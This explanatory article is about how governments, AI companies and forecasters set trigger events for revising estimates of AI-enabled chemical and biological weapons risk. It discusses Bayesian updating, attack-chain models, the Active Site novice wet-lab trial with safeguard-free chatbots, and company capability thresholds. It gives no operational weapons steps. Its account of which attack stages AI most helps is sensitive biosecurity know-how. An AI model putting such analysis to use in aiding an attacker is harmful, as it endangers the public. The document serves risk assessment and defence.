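# Trigger events for revising assessments of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

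## What a trigger is and how an event can change a risk assessment

A trigger event is an observable event that someone names in advance as one that should change a risk estimate or prompt an action. Governments, companies and independent analysts disagree about how much AI helps people build weapons that could kill on a large scale. Attacks with such weapons have been so rare that counting cases, the usual way to settle such a disagreement, hardly works. Some of these groups have therefore stated in advance what would change their views or actions, such as a confirmed attempt in which AI helped or a laboratory trial in which novices succeed.

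These weapons are usually called CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Assessments of AI concentrate on the first two. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained why in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), a February 2026 assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. The company argued that knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons, whereas access to materials is the tighter constraint on radiological and nuclear ones. A language model cannot supply those materials. Anthropic gives radiological and nuclear risks lower priority, but it still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

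Of the remaining two, Anthropic prioritizes biological risk over chemical risk because a single biological attack with pandemic potential could be catastrophic. A chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, and each would give the authorities a chance to intervene. The company also mentions that an attack may come without early warning signs. A trigger that requires harm to have occurred may therefore come too late to be useful.

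### Threat models and uplift

A *threat model* is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what AI adds at each step. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain known kinds of weapons because AI has raised their skills from novice towards expert level. In the second, a better-resourced team, which may include experts, develops a new weapon whose damage could far exceed that of COVID-19. An event can affect the plausibility of one threat model much more than the other. For example, if beginners with a chatbot completed laboratory work that beginners without one had failed at, the first threat model would look more plausible, but the second would change little.

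*Uplift* is how much better a person does a task with AI than with the other tools available. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming the text. In a trial that Anthropic described, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the test group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 a score of 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Yet every participant made critical errors, and a person with a written plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon.

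### The three parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has an observable event, a confirmation standard and an action to take once the event is confirmed. The confirmation standard, which is the easiest part to leave out, sets out what someone must show, and who must show it, before the trigger counts as met. For example, "a confirmed AI-assisted attempt" leaves open whether a plan is enough or the suspect must have obtained materials. It also leaves open whether it is enough that the suspect used a chatbot, or whether investigators must show that the chatbot supplied something a search engine would not have. A company, a police force and a court could each answer these questions differently about the same case.

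US intelligence agencies learned the danger of vague standards from Iraq. According to NIU, the US National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes contained unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required a check on whether analysts express their uncertainty properly. The resulting rules are now in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts choose from fixed terms of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). They must keep these terms separate from their confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning, and may not put the two in one sentence. The same separation would help with triggers, and a standard for confirming a trigger has to specify both the likelihood and the confidence required. For example,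 an agency might think it likely that AI gave a suspect real help but have little confidence in that judgment because it rests on one informant.

The action paired with a trigger can be a revised estimate of the risk or a measure such as tighter safeguards or a halt to a release. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that a named measure will be in place if a named capability or event appears. A *red line* is a trigger that someone has declared to mark the intolerable, usually with a promised response. A developer can take a measure without concluding that the danger is real. Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer comfortably rule out the need for them, which is a weaker claim than saying the model was dangerous. When the potential harm is this large, a modest probability may be enough reason to act.

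Triggers also differ in what they measure. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it; the leading AI companies have written several. A *risk threshold* is a level of expected harm, given as a probability and a severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

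AI has no operating record comparable to the one behind those figures. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared company rules on cyberattacks and found that the same model could cross a capability threshold without crossing one based on expected harm.

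A real-world event, such as an arrest or the publication of an unrestricted model, is evidence that someone may use to revise an estimate of harm. It is different from a test result and from the estimate itself. How much the estimate should change depends on the event.

### Indicators in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts faced this problem long before AI. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of structured techniques for analysts, includes one called indicators, or signposts of change. Analysts list in advance the observable events they would expect if a situation were moving in a certain direction, then review the list periodically. The difficulties the CIA had in mind also arise in assessing AI-enabled weapons: information is incomplete and ambiguous, adversaries hide their intentions, and non-state groups can adapt faster than the people who watch them. Under the ODNI directive,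 analysts should, where appropriate, identify indicators "that, if detected, would alter judgments".

Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that teaches these techniques, defines an indicator of a phenomenon as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without it. Conditions that are merely consistent with the phenomenon therefore don't make a good indicator. The definition refers to a set because several signs may together point to one explanation even when each sign alone has many possible explanations.

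Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), a chapter of a CIA book on the psychology of analysis, uses fever to explain what makes evidence *diagnostic*. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer very little about which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Heuer illustrates this with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value in this example, because he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten to strike and then do nothing. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do have diagnostic value, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing something.

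A suspect's use of a chatbot is, by itself, weak evidence that AI made the suspect more capable. More than a billion people use AI, so investigators will find chat logs on many suspects' devices whether or not the chatbot made any difference to what they could do.

The last of Heuer's eight steps is for analysts to list in advance what would change their minds. Heuer thought that people who have written down their indicators find it harder to explain away an awkward event. Structured techniques of this kind are popular, but it is less clear that they make analysts more accurate. RAND, a US research organisation, found that the intelligence agencies had made little effort to find out whether they do.

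### How far one event should move an estimate

For each piece of evidence, Heuer suggests asking how probable it would be if a given hypothesis were true. With that question answered for both of two rival hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the event = odds before it × (chance of the event if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the event if it is false)

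The fraction in brackets, the likelihood ratio, expresses how diagnostic the event is. At a ratio of one, the event is worthless as evidence.

This example applies the rule to hypothetical figures. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25), to the hypothesis that AI substantially helps small groups build biological weapons. The analyst thinks a confirmed AI-assisted attempt has a 50% chance of occurring in a given year if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, since people may try with AI even where it helps them little. A confirmed attempt is therefore five times as likely if the hypothesis is true, so it raises the odds fivefold to 1.25, a probability of about 56%. A year without a confirmed attempt has a 50% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 90% chance if it is false, so it lowers the analyst's original estimate to about 12%.

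| What the analyst observes | Chance if AI substantially helps | Chance if it does not | Estimate afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed attempt within the year | 50% | 10% | about 56% |
| No confirmed attempt within the year | 50% | 90% | about 12% |
| A weakly diagnostic event | 60% | 50% | about 23% |

Even if the event in the last row were front-page news, an analyst would be wrong to double the estimate because of it, since the formula doesn't include how shocking an event is.

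Writing the two chances down beforehand also shows what it means to explain an event away. Suppose the attempt happens, and a sceptic now decides that attempts were to be expected anyway and raises the second chance from 10% to 40%. The estimate then rises only to about 24%. The sceptic may be right about the 40%, but someone who had committed to 10% a year earlier would at least have to explain the change.

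A report of an AI-assisted attempt is weaker evidence if the analyst accepts it without confirmation. Suppose that each year also brings a 20% chance of a false report, whether or not AI substantially helps. An analyst who accepts any report now has a 60% chance of hearing one if AI substantially helps and a 28% chance if it does not. Hearing one raises the estimate to about 35%, compared with 56% for a confirmed attempt.

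Secrecy has the opposite effect because it makes a year without reported attempts weaker evidence. If a real attempt has only an even chance of becoming public, a quiet year lowers the estimate to about 16% instead of 12%. Heuer illustrated the error of reading too much into silence with a case from 1998, when US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test a nuclear weapon in the near term, and India then did. He advised analysts who are tempted to write that there is no evidence of something to ask whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true. Often they could not expect to see evidence of an attempt by a small group working in private.

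The method's weak point is the source of its probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian networks, more elaborate models that revise many linked probabilities as results arrive from capability tests, exercises in which experts try to misuse an AI model, and real incidents. The paper also reports that it is hard to get well-calibrated figures from experts. Anterola and colleagues point out that cyber estimates can draw on decades of breach reports, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against outcomes. Two people who disagree can use the arithmetic to find the particular probability on which they differ, but not to settle who is right.

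### A threat model as a chain of stages

Threat models break the coarse hypothesis "AI substantially helps" into stages. The technique comes from nuclear engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, give each a probability and combine the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies this approach to AI. The modeller builds a scenario and then quantifies it, using expert judgment where data are lacking.

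If an attacker must get through every stage, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier stages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.5 chance of finding the right information, a 0.1 chance of then getting the materials, and a 0.1 chance of then handling them correctly. The overall chance is 0.005, or one in 200. If an AI system raises the chance of finding the information to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 0.009, still under one in 100. If AI also raises the chance of correct handling to 0.3, the overall chance becomes 0.027, more than five times the starting figure.

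The information stage already stands at 0.5, so even perfect information could at most double the total, whereas a stage at 0.1 could rise tenfold. The events most worth watching are therefore those that reveal a change at the hardest stages. A high score on a written biology exam bears mainly on information. A capable model is likely to get one whether or not novices can use its answers, so the score is much like the weakly diagnostic event in the table. It would be far stronger evidence if novices with AI completed practical work that similar novices failed without it.

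Anterola and colleagues reach the same view using a six-stage chain for biological weapons. Language models have so far helped mostly with information, while the later barriers are largely physical or involve *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. Anterola and colleagues would therefore want a common biological threshold to respond only to uplift at the later stages, where these barriers limit attackers, though they concede that the necessary estimates do not yet exist. They also warn against relying on these barriers for long, because they may be weakened by laboratory automation and *biological design tools*, AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins and other biological parts.

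Different kinds of AI can affect different stages. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a seven-step chain to ESM3, a biological design tool, and concludes that the tool could make four of the steps easier, including some after planning and design. This is an openly subjective judgment of plausibility, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a watch list covering only chatbots would miss some of the risk.

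Simply multiplying the stage probabilities can also make an attack look harder than it is, because an attacker needs only one route through each stage to work. With two independent routes to the materials, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.19. Using that figure in the original chain raises the overall chance of success from 0.005 to 0.0095, without any help from AI. The increase is smaller if the same obstacle blocks both routes. Anterola and colleagues think some stages of the biological chain have alternative routes, which would make a bottleneck less of a barrier than it seems, but they treat the point as unresolved. Where alternatives exist, a trigger event tied to one route may not occur even though attackers are using another.

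The chain gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. Total risk also depends on how many people try and how much harm a successful attempt does. AI could increase the number of attempts without improving anyone's chance of success. A failed AI-assisted attempt is evidence that people are trying. What analysts can learn from it about the chain depends on where it failed and whether investigators can establish what the AI contributed before that point.

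## An expert forecast and laboratory trials as triggers

A survey can establish in advance how much to revise an assessment after a particular event if respondents give two forecasts, one for the world as they expect it and one assuming the event has happened. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute did this for epidemics and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

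Participants forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic, with or without AI, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also forecast this chance under thirteen conditions, each describing something that language models might prove able to do in early 2026. The median expert forecast was 0.3% with no condition and 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Some other conditions produced increases of about the same size, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

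The institute also asked about safeguards, but under a different condition, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to build a particular live virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if, in addition, developers both kept their models' weights private and hardened the models against users who try to bypass their rules, and major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% is therefore a reduction from the 1.25%, although the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, presents it near the 1.5% figure.

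### A trigger that fired five years early

The VCT is a written test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Test-takers must pick out all the correct answers from a list. The survey's condition was that a model match the score of the best of five teams of virologists. Most participants expected no model to do so until after 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to check how well models performed. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) reports that o3 also outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

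The two forecasts are at least consistent with such surprise. A forecaster whose baseline is 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if the condition is met, cannot give the condition more than a 20% chance of being met, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The medians of a group need not follow this rule exactly. The experts' baseline was low partly because they thought the condition was years from being met, and anyone who took the 1.5% literally should have adopted it once the o3 result was in.

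It is hard to establish whether they did, because the institute's summary reports the result but no second forecast from the same 68 people. The closest evidence is a later survey of a different panel, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the same institute, some months after o3 had met the condition. They asked about a slightly broader outcome for 2028, an outbreak that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was again 0.3%.

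The typical estimate was the same after the trigger event as before it. If the earlier conditional forecast had predicted well how informed people would react, the second panel's typical starting estimate should have been nearer to 1.5%. This doesn't show that any individual ignored a commitment. Some members of the second panel may not have heard about o3, and the panel disagreed widely, with the middle half of its answers ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

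There is a reasonable case for staying at 0.3%. An expert who said 1.5% may have assumed that an AI able to beat virologists on the test could also coach a beginner through the work. The o3 result could then have shown only that the test was easier for a language model than the expert had assumed, which would make it weaker evidence of risk than it seemed in advance. But someone who wanted to explain the result away would make the same argument. To find out whether the argument was sound or just an excuse, someone had to test whether models with such scores help people in a *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle physical samples.

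### The Active Site trial

Most earlier trials had tested only what people could write down. In 2024, for example, RAND researchers found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams using a chatbot and those of teams using the internet alone. The few hands-on trials had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,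 and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample. The preregistered main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

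Hardly anyone in either group managed all three.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Statistical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large in AI's favour if AI made no difference. By the usual 5% standard, the gap in growing cells is not quite significant among all participants but is significant among the 128 who attended regularly. The second result deserves some caution because the researchers ran many comparisons, and a few would look significant by luck. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

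Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. After seeing the low completion rates, they combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The best estimate was that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably helped a little, may have made no difference, and is unlikely to have tripled the success rate on a typical task of this kind.

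The trial was easier than a real attacker's project because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. The trial may still have understated what AI can do. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

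### How a model can pass the test while its user fails

The expert who writes a VCT question has already noticed what matters in the experiment, described it in the right terms and left out the rest. A beginner in the laboratory has to do all of that before a model can help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

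The gap between a model's test results and what its users can do is narrower for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The cohorts were small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the longer coding tasks. Even so, the lower end of that interval is about the same as the upper end of the interval for physical tasks in the Active Site trial. The comparison is rough, because one study measured accuracy on questions and the other measured completed laboratory work, but it fits the chain model of an attack, in which information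 and physical skill are separate stages.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that novices' difficulty in carrying out correct answers from the models only partly explained their failures. They looked at the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, a purely computational problem. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

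Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Dividing the 12 successes by those 29 gives a success rate of 41%. This is an upper estimate, because the others might have failed at the bench even with the right pieces and method. But a good part of the failure came before manual skill mattered, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

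This changes what can be inferred from the trial about the future. People may be slow to learn practical skills from a chatbot, whereas developers correct errors in computational advice with each new generation of models. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor biosecurity safeguard. The Active Site trial offers some support for this argument, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on practical knowledge. But very few of those novices finished all three core tasks.

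Developers of new benchmarks have tried to test AI on tasks closer to scientists' daily work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what the scientists should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment unprompted, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, notes that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and so may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. A trigger tied to one of these newer tests would be harder to set off with textbook knowledge than one tied to the VCT, but the test would still not measure whether a beginner could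 carry out the advice.

### What a null result on older models is worth

A trial that finds no significant difference can be strong evidence of no effect or hardly any evidence, depending on its *power*, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The Active Site researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the true rates were so much lower that the trial lost much of its power. They later calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

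Suppose that, before the trial, an analyst thought it equally likely that the mid-2025 models tripled a novice's odds and that they made no difference. A null result had a 27% chance in the first case and about a 95% chance in the second, so by Bayes' rule it should cut the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. If the analyst had instead thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, the probability of a doubling should fall only from 50% to about 40%. The AI group actually did slightly worse, which is somewhat stronger evidence against a large effect than a null result alone.

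Parry and colleagues recorded how forecasters responded to the trial results. Beforehand, the median respondent predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions about who forecasts best. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of estimates narrowed considerably.

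A modest reduction seems about right. The trial covered one group of stages in one threat model, and the AI models it tested were already ageing when the results appeared. METR counted four launches of leading models during the trial. The control group's results will stay useful for longer. Before 2025, experts disagreed about how many beginners could do this work unaided, and later trials can now compare their results with a measured figure.

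The same forecasters put the median risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. In the 2025 study, a written test alone was enough to raise the median expert's estimate to 1.5%, which is higher than either figure, although success in the laboratory is a harder step and should be more alarming. The panels were different, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the comparison suggests that the 2025 panel gave too much weight to a benchmark.

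### Trials with newer models

Later evidence is patchier, and some of it looks more worrying. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and it tested this in a laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks when they have AI. This second finding is closer to a laboratory trigger than the first, which concerns written protocols, but it would show uplift only if the novices were compared with a control group.

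The AI company Reflection described a trial of its own in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The company acknowledged that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

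That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support. Participants used only the model assigned to them, so the trial could at most show whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, not how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection also drew a reassuring conclusion about uplift from a small sample with an outlier, which is a reason to draw no conclusion. The company says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

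Laboratory trials are slow, which limits their use as triggers. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks to assess each new model in between. This can work where a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but not where a release cannot be undone. METR also advises companies to have tested safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters for dangerous biological requests probably took months to develop.

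### From a trial result to an estimate of deaths

Even a clear laboratory result would not show how much danger it implied. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets out a method for estimating that danger from laboratory results. Righetti developed it at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and later became a senior author on the Active Site trial. The paper considers only one threat model, an epidemic that an individual or very small group starts deliberately with an engineered virus.

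The calculation has six inputs. The first is the number of people in each of three groups: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. The next three are the share of each group who could build a suitable virus in a laboratory, an allowance for plots that fail or that the authorities stop, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million. He drew the inputs from past cases, comparisons with other kinds of event, interviews and a forecasting survey.

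Righetti defined a trigger for the AI scenario that someone could check. A randomized trial would have to find that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to build a virus of a certain complexity, and a panel of experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The largest change is then among science graduates, where the share who could do the laboratory work rises from about 1% to about 11%, or from 200,000 people to 2.2 million. He also assumes that graduates become twice as likely to try, although the likelihood remains far below one in a million a year.

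With these changes and no new safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year. The 90% ranges for the annual chance are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before the changes and from 0.15% to 13% after. Much of this uncertainty comes from inputs common to both estimates, so the roughly sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either estimate. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before the changes and 0.6% after.

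| Condition | Whose estimate | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team on the VCT | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to build a virus | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 0.3% | 0.4% |
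| In a new trial, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | Parry and colleagues, all respondents | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| AI adds 10 points to graduates' laboratory success and yields satisfactory plans | Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |

The rows describe different outcomes. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by lone actors or tiny groups, whereas Parry and colleagues' definition includes laboratory accidents. In each estimate, a named result would multiply the risk by between two and seven if nobody responded to it, but the risk in a given year would remain low.

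The Active Site result is less clear than its headline when compared with Righetti's trigger. The trigger requires a rise of 10 percentage points, and the AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the control group's. But the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.62 times the control rate of 6.6%, or about 17%, which would be a rise of nearly 11 points. The trial therefore suggests that a 10-point rise is unlikely but does not quite exclude it. The trial also matches the trigger imperfectly, because most participants were still undergraduates and they completed separate tasks instead of building a whole virus. Anyone who adopts a threshold like this should decide beforehand whether the best estimate has to cross it or whether it is enough that the data cannot rule out a crossing.

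### The sceptics' argument

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argued that threat models went beyond the evidence. It concluded from the studies and AI models available at the time that popular concerns about AI and biological weapons lacked scientific support. It also objected to using tests of a model's biology knowledge to measure danger. It said researchers should instead examine the whole chain leading to harm, including access to materials, specialized skills and laboratory facilities, and should consider biological design tools as well as chatbots.

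Later evidence has supported the criticism of benchmarks. Within months, a model passed a virology test that experts had associated with a fivefold rise in risk, but novices using models of that generation then did not outperform the control group on the core laboratory tasks. Virologists overestimated the success of both groups the most.

The claim about the evidence is out of date. At the end of 2024, a sceptic could point to planning studies that had found little or no benefit from AI. Since then, the trial of computer-based biology tasks, the UK institute's work on protocols and Anthropic's planning trial have all found a large benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September 2026, still calls the evidence mixed, but says uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A sceptic now has to argue that the physical stages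 will keep holding people back. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts makes that harder to argue, because some of what looked like a physical barrier was bad advice from models that developers have since replaced.

Researchers have only partly met the demand for whole-chain analysis. Righetti's model covers the chain from intent to deaths, but many of its inputs are judgments, and the Active Site trial tested a few middle stages with the others supplied. Nearly all of this work concerns novices. The review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons would inform a threat model with far higher potential damage. METR expects these trials to be much harder to run, partly because success is difficult to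 define for work nobody has done before.

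## The capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies release models faster than researchers can run large laboratory trials, so they have to choose safeguards while the danger is still uncertain. Since 2023 the leading companies have based these choices mainly on capability thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, explained it in a 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

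### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging CBRN weapon. A developer whose model can do this promises to offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and to guard its weights so well that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

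People can agree to such a promise while disagreeing about the risk. Those who expect the capability soon expect the promise to produce strong safeguards soon, and those who think it is far off expect the promise to require little more than some testing. A developer can also plan backwards from the threshold and start work on security before a model needs it.

Knowing whether a model has reached the threshold is harder. In the ideal experiment, talented people without expertise would try to make a weapon, some with the model and some without. Nobody could run this experiment safely, so Karnofsky listed substitutes. Researchers could set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, much as the Active Site trial later did. They could also have a human expert play a future AI adviser over a chat service, to learn which steps beginners fail at and whether expert advice helps.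 The easiest substitute is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which can show that it would be a poor adviser but not that it would be a good one.

Easy tests can therefore reassure a company only while its models fail them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing a *limit eval*, the hardest test that anyone could practically run, for use once models pass the easy ones. For example, it could test whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it lacked the dangerous capability, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had it.

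Karnofsky suggested two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: the ability to advise non-experts, and the ability to help a moderately resourced state programme deploy far more damaging weapons. He looked for capabilities that carried a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.

Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured similar commitments from sixteen companies to produce such frameworks by the next summit, in France. The text, which Anterola and colleagues quote, calls for thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and in effect leaves each company to set its own. METR later examined twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development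 in eight.

According to Karnofsky, none of the companies explained how they had arrived at their early thresholds. He did not fault them for this, because thorough research could have taken years and models would have kept improving in the meantime.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision

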